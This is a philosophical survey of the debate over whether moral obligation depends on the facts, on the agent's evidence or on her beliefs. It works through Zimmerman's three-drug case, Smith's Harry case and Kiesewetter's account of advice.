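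Most other prospectivists, as Smith points out, have not followed Zimmerman this far. Littlejohn gives a good reason to hesitate. He describes a father choosing between two vaccines that protect his daughter equally well against cervical cancer. One also protects her against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus. The father counts this against it because he thinks the danger of infection will discourage sex before marriage, so he lets her have only the other vaccine. Littlejohn thinks this father plainly fails his daughter, and fears that a theory that takes people's moral uncertainty into account will justify his choice.

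Zimmerman can reply that the father's opinion isn't evidence, any more than Jill's hunch is. That reply works if the father has simply made up his mind. It is less convincing if everyone he trusted taught him the same thing, because then he does seem to have some evidence for it. Zimmerman must either say that the father had better moral evidence available or accept that he ought to choose the worse vaccine. Subjectivism had the same problem with sincere inquisitors, and making values depend on evidence reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

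Zimmerman doesn't think that the prospectively best option is always the one with the highest expectable value. In his later book, he says that one ought to choose one's "best bet", and he mentions several difficulties with simply maximizing expectable value. One is that some outcomes may be so momentous that they outweigh everything else, however improbable they are. In the break-even formula, the break-even probability shrinks towards zero as the possible loss grows, and if the loss were infinite, no chance of it would be small enough to accept. Another difficulty is that evidence can be more or less reliable. A trial with thousands of patients may put one drug's risk of serious side effects at 1 in 100, while an educated guess puts another drug's risk at the same level. Their expected values may be equal, but most patients would prefer the first drug.

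These exceptions make the view more plausible but harder to apply. In the three-drug case, almost any reasonable account of a good bet favours the safe drug. But in cases where these accounts disagree, someone who knows only that she ought to choose her best bet still has to work out which option that is.

### Jackson's demand for guidance and Feldman's refusal

Jackson had his own reason for thinking that good results don't settle what Jill should do. He said that people would be horrified if she gave one of the risky drugs, even if it happened to cure John. As Feldman quotes him, he concluded that a guide to action "must in some appropriate sense be present to the agent's mind". Jill can act on the odds, but not on the fact that a particular drug would cure John, because she can't tell which drug it is.

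People usually ask what they ought to do in order to decide what to do, so it is reasonable to want moral theories to guide them. But Jackson's demand for such guidance doesn't clearly favour prospectivism. If Jill has overlooked a warning in her notes, the warning may be part of her available evidence without being present to her mind in any ordinary sense. A stricter reading of the demand therefore comes closer to supporting subjectivism.

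Feldman also denies that expected value is any easier to act on than actual value. To work out what would actually be best, Jill has to know all her options, their consequences and how good they would be. To work out expected values, she has to know the value and probability of every *possible* outcome of every option, and then do a lot of arithmetic. Feldman cites a website that says American doctors can prescribe at least 24,000 drugs. Jill could also vary the doses or combine the drugs, so she has millions of options, each with thousands of possible outcomes. In one, John recovers from an upset stomach, feels affectionate towards his wife and fathers a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. John would be "dead and buried" before Jill finished her calculations.

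Some defenders of expected value have said that rough estimates are good enough. Feldman answers that rough guesses about actual value should then be good enough too, so the objectivist can keep her theory. But this reply fails in the three-drug case. Even a very rough estimate of expected value will lead Jill to the safe drug, while even a careful guess about which drug is actually best will not, because she already knows that the safe drug isn't the best one. Feldman is right that nobody calculates expected values in full. That is a serious problem for anyone who recommends expected value because it is easy to calculate, but it doesn't make objectivism any more plausible.

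Zimmerman can mostly avoid this dispute. In *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, Zimmerman (2006) rejects maximizing actual value and maximizing what the agent perceives as actual value, and defends a refined version of maximizing expected value. He concedes that people who can't tell what they ought to do may not get a very helpful answer when they ask what to do in that case. But he uses the three-drug case as a counterexample to objectivism, and a view can survive that counterexample without being easy to use.

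Feldman doesn't accept the counterexample either. He says that if the right act is the one with the best results, Jill does the objectively wrong thing by giving the safe drug, but nobody could justifiably blame her for failing to give the best one. Like Moore on the reckless driver, he separates what people ought to do from what they deserve blame for. He also doubts that the complaint about guidance had any merit.

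But ignorance normally excuses people because they didn't realise they were acting wrongly. If objectivism is true and Jill knows it, she gives the safe drug knowing that it is wrong. She would also be right to do the same tomorrow for another patient with the same complaint. It is odd to call an act wrong when a good doctor would knowingly choose it every time. And when Jill asks which drug to give, she isn't asking which one she could be excused for giving.

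Feldman does show that expected value is a poor test of blame. He describes a doctor who has been drinking too much and keeps making mistakes in his calculations. In frustration, the doctor hands his patient the first bottle he finds in a drawer of free samples, which happens to be the treatment with the highest expected value. Prospectivists and objectivists can agree that he is surely to blame, because no one deserves credit for doing what they ought to do by luck. Feldman even allows that calculating expected values may be sensible when a doctor has only a few treatments to choose from and can look up their success rates, which is very nearly the situation in the three-drug case.

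### What one case can prove

Objectivism is a claim about every choice, so one genuine counterexample would refute it. Whether Jill's case is one depends on what people mean when they say that she should give the safe drug. Spelman imagines that a better-informed doctor later tells her which risky drug was the cure. Jill might well say, "I guess that means I should have prescribed" that one. Similarly, jurors who convicted a man on strong evidence and later learned that he had been framed might say that they should not have convicted him. If "should" has one sense that depends on the facts and another that depends on the evidence, an objectivist can accept what everyone says about Jill before she acts and insist that the later remark is about her real obligation. Spelman lists Feldman among those who treat the objective sense as primary.

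Spelman thinks he can repair the argument by replacing "should" with "moral obligation". Jill may say afterwards that she should have given the other drug, but she would never say that she had violated a moral obligation. The same is true of a hotel guest who sees smoke coming from a room and sets off the fire alarm. Someone has wired the alarm to a bomb, and the explosion kills several people whom the fire would not have harmed. The guest may say afterwards that she shouldn't have touched the alarm, but she would not admit to having violated an obligation.

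This is good evidence about how people talk, but weaker evidence against objectivism than Spelman suggests. Telling someone that she has violated a moral obligation sounds like an accusation. People may refuse to say it about Jill because they don't blame her, and Feldman also thinks they shouldn't blame her. So the hindsight examples can't settle the dispute by themselves. Zimmerman's argument is stronger here because it concerns what a conscientious person would do before she knows how things will turn out, when nobody is accusing her of anything.

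Even if the case refutes objectivism, it doesn't show which view should replace it. Jill would give the safe drug whether she maximized expected value or chose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The two rules give different results for a drug that kills one patient in a million and completely cures the rest. Even if death is valued at −10,000, this drug's expected value is almost 50, which is higher than the safe drug's. But its worst outcome is death, so someone who followed the second rule would not prescribe it.

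The case refutes the simplest form of subjectivism, on which a person ought to do what she believes is best, because Jill believes that one of the risky drugs is better than the safe one. But it does not show that evidence matters rather than belief, because it does not refute Prichard's subjectivism, which was about what a person thinks *likely enough*. Jill thinks that each risky drug is as likely to kill as to cure, and her evidence supports that estimate, so she ought to give the safe drug whether her duty depends on the estimate or on the evidence for it. The two views disagree only about a doctor who is more confident than her evidence warrants, like Jill in the version where she has a hunch.

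## Objectivist replies and the search for a stable view, 2010–2021

Zimmerman's argument against objectivism begins with the premise that a conscientious agent never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong overall. Peter Graham rejected this premise in his 2010 paper *In Defense of Objectivism About Moral Obligation*. According to Mason, Graham holds that some wrongs are worse than others, and that people sometimes ought to do something they know is wrong to avoid risking a worse wrong. Jill commits a minor wrong if she gives John a partial cure when a complete one is available, but a very serious wrong if she kills him. So she can believe objectivism, give him the safe partial cure and still be conscientious.

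The chapter *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* defends objectivism with the same account of conscientiousness, on which a conscientious person's concern to avoid acting wrongly varies with how wrong each of her options is. Similarly, someone who hates being in debt might borrow ten pounds to avoid an even chance of owing ten thousand.

A review of Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2014), in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that objectivists could reply that his premise may seem true only because conscientious people can usually find something permissible to do. On this view, Jill may have to settle for a wrong option because she can't identify a permissible one. But the reviewer also points out that it would be odd for her to think "I know this is wrong, but . . ." as she gives John the safe drug. If you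 break a lunch date to drive an injured stranger to hospital, you think that your good reason makes it right, not that you are doing wrong for a good reason. Graham has to say that Jill's case is different because one of her options would have no downside, even though she can't tell which.

Objectivists may find this less odd than others do, because they already believe that blameless people often act wrongly. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham (2021) gives the example of Chen, who can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. All her evidence indicates that the light will come on and nothing else will happen. In fact, flipping the switch will set off a bomb that kills twenty innocent people. An objectivist says that Chen would act wrongly by flipping the switch but would not be to blame, much like someone who takes another person's identical jacket from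 a cloakroom by mistake. She would even be to blame for *not* flipping it, since as far as she knows she would be refusing to help when she could do so easily and without harm.

Spelman objects to objectivism on the grounds that people who violate moral obligations deserve punishment, just as people who break the law are subject to legal punishment. If so, objectivism implies that a doctor deserves punishment when a drug she reasonably thought was safe kills her patient, which is implausible. But the law excuses some people who break it, such as those acting under duress, and objectivists can say that ignorance excuses the doctor. Jill needs a different excuse, because she knows that the safe drug is not the best one. On Graham's view, she is excused because every alternative she could identify was worse or risked a much graver wrong.

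### Is this prospectivism under another name?

Zimmerman replied in his 2014 book that Graham's objectivism differs from prospectivism only in terminology. The arithmetic of the three-drug case supports him. Suppose the gravity of a wrong is the difference in value between what someone does and the best thing she could have done. On Zimmerman's figures, the safe drug falls 10 short of the best option and a lethal drug falls 150 short. A risky drug that is equally likely to be the best option or lethal has an expected shortfall of 75, so Jill should give the safe drug.

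The two methods will always agree if Graham measures a wrong by how far the value of the chosen option falls short of the value of the best one. Jill's expected shortfall is the expected value of the best option, whichever it turns out to be, minus the expected value of the option she chooses. The first quantity is the same whatever she chooses, so the option with the smallest expected shortfall also has the highest expected value.

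Graham could measure wrongs in some other way. If all wrongs were equally grave, for instance, Jill would do best to pick a risky drug at random. Smith thinks Graham therefore faces a dilemma. If his theory recommends different acts from Zimmerman's, its recommendations are implausible, and if it recommends the same acts, it isn't a serious challenge to Zimmerman.

The second half of the dilemma is less damaging than it sounds, because people who hold different theories can recommend the same act and disagree about whether it is wrong. Graham still wants Jill to give the safe drug, and he aims to show that an objectivist can do so with a clear conscience. If he succeeds, Zimmerman's argument fails.

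Mason asks why anyone should care about that disagreement. She imagines an agent who can tell a lie or choose between two other options. One of those two will cause a death and the other will have only good results, but the agent can't tell which is which. Graham says that the agent ought to lie although lying is wrong, and a prospectivist says that lying is right although it isn't the best thing the agent could do. Mason sees no point in using "wrong" for what everyone already calls "not the best".

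She then considers whether wrongness could have its own scale, independent of how bad anything is. Suppose a deity ranked acts from slightly wrong to terribly wrong. If the ranking assigned quantities, people could weigh them against probabilities, but the quantities would play the same role as amounts of badness. If it gave only an order, nobody could say whether a minor wrong that was sure to occur was better than a small chance of a major one. She concludes that Graham's view is either unworkable or the same as hers in clumsier terms.

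This argument works against Graham's view as a rival guide to action, but it is less effective against the ordinary belief that wrongness involves more than falling short of the best. Many people think that killing one person is a more serious wrong than failing to save two, although two deaths are worse than one. A prospectivist can include the extra seriousness of killing in her scale of value, as Zimmerman's broad use of "best" allows. Her view then differs from Graham's only in wording, and it is not obvious which of them has relabelled the other's view.

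### Almost certainly wrong

Smith had already raised two objections to Zimmerman's premise in 2011. The first concerns a doctor, Jill, who isn't sure which moral theory is true. Zimmerman allows a conscientious person to *risk* acting wrongly. If Jill's evidence supports a 0.9998 chance that objectivism is correct, giving the safe drug is very probably wrong, but she should still give it because the risky drugs have far lower expected values. The same is true if the chance of wrongdoing rises to 0.99998, and so on indefinitely. But if she justifiably believes that giving the safe drug is wrong, Zimmerman says that a conscientious person would refuse. Smith can't see what could justify treating this belief so differently from a 0.99998 chance.

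Zimmerman could answer that believing something is different from thinking it extremely probable. If you hold one of a million lottery tickets, you may think your ticket will almost certainly lose without flatly believing that it will. The distinction is real, but it is hard to see why so much should depend on it. A conscientious person cares about what she might do to John, and John's prospects hardly change when Jill's confidence in a moral theory rises from 99.998% to full belief. Graham's view avoids the sudden jump because, on his view, a conscientious person considers both how likely a wrong is and how grave it would be.

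Bykvist (2018), in *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman’s Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, also argues for giving up the premise. He thinks a conscientious agent who is uncertain about fundamental moral questions can rationally choose an option guaranteed to be wrong. Suppose she can't decide between two moral theories. Each implies that one of two bold acts is right and the other monstrous, but they disagree about which is which, and both imply that a third, cautious act is slightly wrong. She knows the cautious act is wrong whichever theory is true, but it still seems the decent thing to do.

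### Harry's case

Smith thought her second objection was worse for Zimmerman because it turns his own argument against prospectivism. In her example, a doctor, Harry, can leave his patient Renee's moderately serious tremor untreated or give her treatment F or treatment G. Under any of these options, she may recover, but she may also lose the use of a hand or foot. Smith assigns a value of 10 to a cure, −10 to a continuing tremor, −20 to losing the use of the right foot, −100 to losing the use of the left hand and −150 to losing the use of the right hand.

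| Option | Worst outcome | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | The tremor continues and Renee loses the use of her right foot | −30 |
| Treatment F | The tremor continues and she loses the use of her left hand | −110 |
| Treatment G | The tremor continues and she loses the use of her right hand | −160 |

Harry has no way to estimate the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him that leaving Renee untreated does not maximize expectable value (Zimmerman's version of expected value), but doesn't tell him which treatment does. Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor would leave Renee untreated because the worst outcomes of the treatments are so much worse. Yet if prospectivism is true, Harry knows that leaving her untreated is wrong.

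Harry's case parallels Jill's. Jill knows that the safe drug isn't actually best, but gives it because she can't tell which drug is. Harry likewise knows that doing nothing isn't prospectively best, but does nothing because he can't tell which treatment is. If Jill's case refutes objectivism, Harry's refutes prospectivism and supports the rule that one ought to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But the case of a doctor who knew even less than Harry could then refute that rule too. Smith calls it a "wild conclusion" that this rule is the true account of moral obligation. She concludes instead that this form of argument is defective and can't establish any account.

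She also gives probabilities that would make the colleague's advice true. Without treatment, Renee has only a 20% chance of recovering from the tremor and a 90% chance of losing the use of her foot. With treatment F, she has a 90% chance of recovering and a 1% chance of losing the use of her left hand. The expectable values are:

- No treatment: 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −24
- Treatment F: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 7

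Harry's case is less clear than Jill's, because anyone who knew these odds would be appalled to see him do nothing. He knows that at least one treatment is a better bet than doing nothing, and he might suspect that the danger to Renee's hands is small. But the other treatment may be disastrous, so he has good reason not to choose between them blindly.

Zimmerman had already said that he rejected objectivism because of what Jill's case shows, not because he wanted a more helpful theory. Smith replies that prospectivism is plausible only because people can use it when they can't use objectivism, and that nobody would have reason to adopt it if everyone were omniscient.

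### Zimmerman changes his view

In 2014 Zimmerman conceded, in a passage that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes, that "if Harry is conscientious, he will choose option E", which is to do nothing. Zimmerman kept his premise about conscientious agents, so he had to change his account of evidence. On the new account, a person's obligations depend only on the evidence of which she has "availed herself". The only probabilities that count are degrees of confidence that she both actually has and is justified in having by her evidence. Where she has no such probabilities, some other principle applies. Harry has none, so he may be right to leave Renee untreated.

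This rescues the argument but has a considerable drawback. The review describes someone who must choose quickly between two acts. Both could bring the same benefit, but one could be disastrous and the other is at worst neutral. She hasn't thought about the probabilities, so she decides she ought to take the safer option. Then she finds she has another moment to think, realises that the riskier act is much more likely to bring the benefit and very unlikely to cause a disaster, and changes her mind.

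She would naturally say that her first judgement was mistaken and that thinking had shown her what she ought to do. Zimmerman has to say that her first judgement was correct and that her obligation changed when she thought further. He can add that people are often obliged to think further, so his view doesn't encourage laziness. But it gives an odd account of why they do so. A person who wanted only to know her present obligations could discard her unjustified beliefs without forming better ones. The reviewer objects that no conscientious person would be content with that if she could do more.

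Forgetting raises a similar problem. Suppose you borrow a book, promise to return it and then forget about it. The owner surely still has a right to have it back. On Zimmerman's new view, whether the owner has that right depends on whether the justified beliefs you still have make returning the book your best option, and they may not. Zimmerman may have to say that a sufficiently forgetful borrower has done nothing wrong.

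The revision also makes moral blindness harder to condemn. The reviewer mentions a Nazi doctor who experiments on prisoners and honestly believes that their suffering does not matter. If all the evidence available to the doctor counted, Zimmerman could say that anyone has enough evidence that human suffering matters. But if only the evidence the doctor has used counts, the prisoners' rights seem to depend on whether he appreciates why their suffering matters. Bykvist likewise finds the revision's implications "very troubling" and says they conflict with all traditional moral theories and with Zimmerman's earlier view.

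Returning to available evidence would not solve every problem, because people may be able to get several pieces of evidence separately but not together. Fassio raises this problem in *Perspectivism, Accessibility and the Failure of Conjunction Agglomeration* for views on which what people ought to do depends on facts potentially available to them. Suppose a doctor has time to open only one of two files. The first would support giving a drug, and the second withholding it. Each file is available to her, but not both together, so it is unclear which choice her available evidence supports.

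Spelman goes further. He says that one of the main reasons to leave objectivism, that it can't condemn unreasonable risks as wrong, is also a reason to move from prospectivism to subjectivism. On his view, people act wrongly only when they are to blame, and he accepts that they therefore rarely act wrongly. He also accepts that if Hitler believed commanding genocide was best, he did nothing impermissible in commanding it, although we can still say that it was not in fact best. Few philosophers would accept that conclusion to preserve a theory of obligation, so prospectivists have a strong reason to find a way to resist the move to subjectivism.

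### Mason's argument from risk

Mason tries to settle on a view in which the right act depends on the beliefs, probabilities and understanding of value that a reasonable person would have in the agent's position. She calls this view "moderate objective prospectivism", but she doesn't think either of the usual arguments supports it.

Jackson argues that a moral theory must guide people. Advice can range from "put one foot in front of the other" to "correctly balance magnanimity and justice", and whether it guides someone depends on what she can understand. An unreasonable doctor may not be able to work out what a reasonable doctor would do, so Mason's own theory won't always guide her. Subjectivism has the same problem. If someone doesn't know what to think about whether keeping a promise is more important than producing good consequences, and asks Ross, he has to tell her to do what she thinks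 is right, which doesn't help her.

The other argument appeals to the conscientious agent, but neither what she will do nor what she would ideally hope to do favours prospectivism over objectivism. She will act on her own best judgement, which is all that anyone can do. She would ideally hope in one sense to do what is actually best and in another to do what is rational.

Mason's own argument starts from Jackson's verdict that Jill shouldn't give John a risky drug. She thinks this is obvious because Jill shouldn't take a substantial risk of killing him, so risk already affects what is right. To explain why, Mason distinguishes caring about the *amount* of good one does from caring only about doing the *most* good, which she calls "bestness fetishism". A tennis player might have to choose between a strategy that will win her many points but not the match and two others, one of which will bring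 a resounding victory and the other a heavy defeat, without knowing which is which. She should gamble on one of those two, because in tennis only winning counts. But John is much better off partly cured than dead, even if he could have been completely cured.

A company that wants to make as much money as possible also differs from the tennis player. Its directors would be foolish to program its computers to choose whichever investment was most likely to be the most profitable, however large the possible losses. They would want a program that balanced possible gains against the risk of loss. Mason thinks morality works the same way whenever what is right depends on how much good an act will do.

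Some moral rules don't provide a second-best option. Suppose someone must press one of three buttons. The first will kill one person. Of the other two, one will kill a thousand people and the other nobody, but she can't tell which is which. A strict absolutist's only instruction is to kill no one, so he can't recommend a second-best button. Mason doesn't count this as a defect, and compares it to a sponge cake recipe that lists brown sugar as a substitute for white sugar but has no instructions for someone without eggs.

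Mason's prospectivism therefore has a narrower scope than Zimmerman's. His depends on the assumption that any acceptable moral theory can assign comparable values to outcomes, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that theories which can't do this are incompatible with his view. Mason doesn't argue against absolutists. She argues only that people who base rightness at least partly on goodness should take risk into account.

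Harry's case doesn't worry Mason much. She thinks that if rightness depends on the doctor's actual beliefs, the colleague's remark is true only relative to the colleague's information, and doing nothing may still be prospectively best for Harry. If rightness depends on reasonable beliefs instead, she agrees with Smith that such counterexamples exist. A doctor may know that a more reasonable doctor could identify the best treatment, but be unable to identify it herself and so sensibly play safe. Mason thinks this only shows that we also need a subjective "ought" for people who can't work out what prospectivism requires.

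An objectivist can say the same about Jill, as Mason admits. Her case against objectivism then depends on whether risk belongs in the account of what is right or only in the account of how to pursue it sensibly. The company's directors, for example, want profit and treat caution as a means to it. Mason replies that "right" is an instruction to an agent, and that an instruction to promote good should take account of what the agent can know. We can call whatever would have the best results "best". This is a reasonable proposal about usage, but an objectivist could reject it without contradicting himself.

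### One "ought" or several?

Perhaps both sides can keep the word "wrong" and use it in different senses. Parfit thought that all his senses of "wrong" were useful, and Smith distinguishes an objective "ought" from a subjective one. On a view like hers, Jill objectively ought to give John the drug that would cure him and subjectively ought to give him the safe one. Dorsey's *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question* gives the two kinds of morality different roles. Objective morality, insofar as it is fundamental, determines whether people's acts in fact meet morality's requirements.

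Kiesewetter agrees that these distinctions can be useful, but he thinks objectivists and prospectivists still have a real disagreement about the "overall ought", his term for the one people use when they ask "What ought I to do?" in order to decide. In *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, Fox (2019) explains why adding more senses doesn't help. Someone who knows what she ought to do subjectively and what she ought to do objectively may still ask what she ought to do all things considered. If "all things considered" also has a subjective and an objective sense, she has to ask again, and at some point she needs a single answer.

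Graham makes the same reply, so the insistence on one answer doesn't by itself favour prospectivism. He thinks the dispute is about the wrongness that ultimately concerns a conscientious person when she deliberates, which is also what Kantians and utilitarians disagree about.

The blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) questions whether the two sides have much left to disagree about. According to the post, Graham is right that a conscientious person ultimately cares about something objective that comes in degrees, his opponents are right that she should decide what to do by asking what is sensible on her evidence, and these claims are compatible.

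It also argues that wrongness can't be a conscientious person's ultimate concern. Suppose someone will later be able to help a lot, help a little or do nothing, and expects that she will wrongly help only a little. She then learns that, through no fault of her own, she may become unable to help at all, in which case doing nothing would be permissible. If she mainly wanted to avoid wrongdoing, she should welcome this news. But a good person would be sorry to lose the chance to help. This is a serious problem for Graham, whose reply to Zimmerman relies on a person who weighs wrongs against one another, but less of one for Mason, who weighs amounts of good.

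Kiesewetter is right that a person who has to decide needs one answer. Jill's is to give the safe drug, and nobody in this dispute would advise her differently. But after a decision is made, people also ask what the person ought to have done. When Jill says in hindsight that she should have prescribed the other drug, she is learning something for next time, as Mason suggests, and her objective use of "should" does no harm.

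### What guidance requires

Jackson's demand for guidance remained influential despite Mason's and Feldman's criticisms. Graham asks who is supposed to be able to use a moral theory, and how. It can't be everyone, because small children and people who always make mistakes in logic can't use any theory. A theory also can't be required to settle every choice, since no plausible theory determines whether he should have orange juice or apple juice with breakfast.

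Graham then argues that people can use objective theories even when they are uncertain. Someone who cares only about her own well-being may believe hedonism, the theory that how well off she is depends on the pleasures and pains in her life. If she doesn't know how much she would enjoy each of her options, she can use hedonism to value the possible outcomes and a reasonable decision theory to choose between the options. Nobody would say that hedonism must be false because she also needed a decision theory. Jill could use an objective moral theory in the same way. A critic might object that she isn't using the moral theory alone, but Graham replies that people also need logic to apply a subjective theory, and nobody counts that against the theory.

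This is a good answer to the charge that objectivism is useless. But following the decision theory leads Jill to give the safe drug, which is wrong according to objectivism. She is using objectivism's values for the outcomes while ignoring its implication that her act is wrong, so Graham still needs his account of minor wrongs to explain why she may do that.

Way and Whiting (2016), in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, examine a more precise argument against objectivism. Its first premise is that if you ought to do something, you must be able to do it for the reasons that make it what you ought to do. Its second premise is that you can't act for reasons that lie outside your perspective. The conclusion is that those reasons must lie within your perspective, so objectivism is false.

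The argument depends on what "able" means. A tennis player on a plane with her racket in the hold still has the general ability to serve, because she has the skill, but she can't serve at that moment. Doctors likewise have a general ability to prescribe a drug because it will save someone's life, even when they don't know that a particular drug would do so. Objectivists can agree that duties require this general ability. Their opponents need the stronger claim that duties require people to be able to act for the right reasons at that moment.

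The philosopher Errol Lord had defended the stronger claim by arguing that people can't have a duty unless they are able to fulfil it in a way that deserves credit. Way and Whiting answer with a doctor who believes she can give either of two drugs to a patient with a painful, fatal disease. One would save his life and the other would only relieve his suffering. She is unable to give the first but has no way of knowing this, and she gives the second. Since people can't have a duty to do what they can't do, she ought to relieve his suffering. But she deserves no credit for doing so, because as far as she knew she could have saved him.

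One might reply that she ought to *try* to save the patient. Way and Whiting respond by supposing that something prevents her from trying. They also give a version in which saving the patient is worth 1, relieving his suffering is worth 0.8, and, given what she knows, the probability that she can give the life-saving drug is 0.7. Trying to save him then has an expected value of only 0.7, so she ought to relieve his suffering, but they think it would be callous of her not to try to save him. This version is less convincing. Not trying seems callous because we think a life matters far more than these figures imply. If relief were worth four-fifths as much as survival, choosing it might be reasonable.

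Fox tries to avoid these difficulties by assuming much less. His first premise is only that a moral theory can *sometimes* correctly guide someone's action. His second is that if objectivism is true, this never happens. In *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, he supports the second premise by arguing that being correctly guided by a theory requires reasoning correctly from it to an action, which requires being able to believe things for the right reasons. But he thinks objectivists about what people ought to do must also be objectivists about what they ought to believe, and that this makes believing for the right reasons impossible.

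The link between action and belief is the most disputable part of this argument. An objectivist might say that evidence determines what we ought to believe, while the facts determine what we ought to do. Fox replies with the two-drug case, in which a doctor's evidence misleadingly favours the lethal treatment. On this view, she ought to believe that she ought to give that treatment, but she ought not to intend to give it. Fox finds this implausible because it is irrational to believe that you ought to do something without intending to do it. The objectivist can admit that she would be irrational and deny that people always ought to be rational when their evidence is misleading. That reply is consistent, but it leaves objectivism even further from answering the question a doctor asks when she has to decide.

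A 2021 proposal lets objectivists agree that Jill ought to give the safe drug by adding a duty not to act recklessly, which competes with people's other duties. Picking at random between the cure and the poison is reckless partly because Jill doesn't know which is which. Her ignorance is a fact about her situation, so the facts can make the safe drug the one she ought to give. If she learned which drug was the cure, giving it would no longer be reckless, and it would be the drug she ought to give.

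On Graham's definitions, however, this is no longer objectivism. He doesn't let objectivists appeal to facts about a person's beliefs or evidence, and he calls any view that combines such facts with others "ecumenism". He also counts Zimmerman and Kiesewetter as ecumenists, because they think that obligations depend partly on what a person is actually able to do. But the new proposal still differs from theirs in cases like Chen's. She has no reason to think that flipping a light switch is reckless, so the duty to avoid recklessness doesn't apply. Someone who otherwise looks to the facts must therefore still say that she ought to leave the light off.

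## Whose evidence counts: advice, better information and inquiry, 2010–2025

Chen doesn't know that her light switch will set off a bomb. If a passer-by who did know shouted that she ought not to touch it, most people would think he was right. This is awkward for prospectivists, because their view implies that, on the evidence Chen had before he shouted, she ought to flip the switch and help Gomez find her wallet.

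The three-drug case raises the same difficulty. On Jill's evidence, she ought to give John the safe drug. Suppose her colleague Jack knows which of the risky drugs is the cure and tells her, "You ought to give him that one." His advice is obviously good, but if what Jill ought to do depends on her evidence, what he said seems false. Kiesewetter calls this the problem of advice and counts it among the most serious challenges to the evidence-relative view, which he defends.

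Graham turned the problem into an argument for objectivism, and Mason quotes it. In his Promise case, a man has promised Kenneth that he will turn on a light at 6 p.m. It is now 6 p.m., but all the man's evidence indicates that it isn't. He asks a friend what he is obliged to do. She knows about the promise, knows the time, and knows that he has no evidence of the time. She tells him that he is obliged to turn on the light, and Graham thinks she is plainly right. No plausible theory that bases obligations on the man's own beliefs or evidence implies this obligation, so Graham concludes that objectivism is true.

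Mason replies that the argument is circular. Prospectivists agree that the friend's remark is natural and helpful but deny that it is straightforwardly true. They still have to explain why it is such a good thing to say.

Objectivists have a similar problem, though. Suppose Jill asks another colleague, who knows exactly as much as she does. He would be irresponsible to recommend a risky drug, so he tells her she ought to give the safe one. This is also good advice, but objectivism implies that it is false. Objectivists can easily explain why a fully informed adviser speaks the truth, but most advisers know only a little more than the people they advise.

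### Three explanations of good advice

In 2008 Zimmerman said that Jack's statement is false but that Jack is justified in making it, because telling Jill is the best thing he can do for John. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, objects that Jill would think Jack's advice was correct, not just a lie he was allowed to tell. Jack is also telling her what he sincerely thinks, not trying to deceive her. According to Kiesewetter, Zimmerman himself no longer seems satisfied with his 2008 reply.

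Mason finds the idea of a justified lie "clumsy" and suggests that Jack's statement is shorthand for saying that his own evidence supports giving that drug. Jill would ask Jack how he knows, and would soon have the same evidence as he does. She wouldn't simply obey, or answer that his statement is false because her own evidence supports the safe drug.

This describes well how colleagues talk, but it implies that Jack and Jill are talking about different things. Suppose Jill has concluded that she ought to give the safe drug. Jack says, "No, you ought to give the other one", and she replies, "You're right." If she was talking about her evidence and he was talking about his, he hasn't contradicted her and she has nothing to take back. Mason could answer that Jack is rejecting Jill's decision rather than her statement, as people do when they say "No, don't do that", but this explains Jack's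 "no" better than Jill's "You're right".

Jill's evidence changes during the conversation, so a prospectivist has to say whether her duty depends on the evidence she has when someone makes a judgement about it or when she acts. Kiesewetter's own solution is to choose the time of action. By the time Jill writes the prescription, Jack will have told her which drug is the cure, and her evidence will support giving it. His statement is therefore true, partly because making it gives her that evidence.

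The same explanation covers the Promise case. The man can infer from his friend's answer that it is 6 p.m., so by the time he reaches the switch, he has evidence that he ought to turn on the light. The friend can therefore speak the truth even though the man's obligation depends on the man's own evidence, so Graham's argument fails.

Kiesewetter has another reason for choosing the time of action, which doesn't involve an adviser's statement. If Jill knows that other people in the room can identify the cure, she should say that she doesn't yet know what she ought to do, rather than confidently announce that she ought to give the safe drug. This makes sense if her duty depends on what she will have learned by the time she acts, but not if it depends on her present evidence, which clearly favours the safe drug.

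One objection is that Jack doesn't think about Jill's future evidence. He knows which drug is the cure and concludes directly that she ought to give it. Kiesewetter replies that a statement can depend on conditions the speaker never considers. Jill ought to do something only if she is alive, but nobody checks this before advising her. Advisers normally take it for granted that the person they advise will learn from them.

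More worryingly, advice can make itself true. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes someone who asks a trusted guru which of two options to choose. The guru knows that one would be disastrous. If he perversely recommends it, his advice gives her good reason to think it the better option, so on Zimmerman's view she ought to choose it, and the guru has told her the truth. Kiesewetter's view seems to have the same consequence.

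Kiesewetter accepts that advice can help make itself true, but he adds that advisers should do more than say true things. They should help people achieve what they care about, and the guru has done the opposite. *How to Guide with Words* (Kim 2025) similarly treats moral advice as a distinctive speech act that aims to guide someone's deliberation. If so, it is not strange for a remark to be true but terrible advice. It is still uncomfortable to say that the guru answered the question correctly.

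### Advice that arrives too late

Suppose Jack discovers which drug is the cure but can't reach Jill before she has to prescribe. He says to himself, "She ought to give him the other one."

An objectivist thinks Jack is right. Zimmerman's justified lie doesn't help here, because a lie that nobody hears has no point, so Jack simply believes something false. If Mason is correct, Jack's remark is true as a summary of his evidence but has no bearing on whether Jill acts rightly.

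Kiesewetter thinks the remark is false, because Jill will have no evidence about which risky drug is the cure, and giving either would be far too dangerous. He says Jack will regret being out of earshot, but should agree on reflection that she ought to give the safe drug. Jack can still say what she ought to do *relative to all the facts*, as long as he doesn't confuse this with what she ought to do.

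That seems the right verdict on Jill, but it oddly implies that while Jack is phoning her and doesn't know whether she will answer, he also doesn't know whether she ought to give the cure. Mason's account avoids this, because Jack's words mean the same thing whether or not the call gets through. Mason's account better explains what he says to himself, while Kiesewetter's better explains how he could answer Jill's question if she picked up.

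Jill may also get Jack's advice in time but not trust it. Kiesewetter says that if her distrust is unreasonable, she ought to give the cure, because Jack's advice is evidence she could use. If she has good reason to distrust him, she ought to give the safe drug, even though he is telling the truth.

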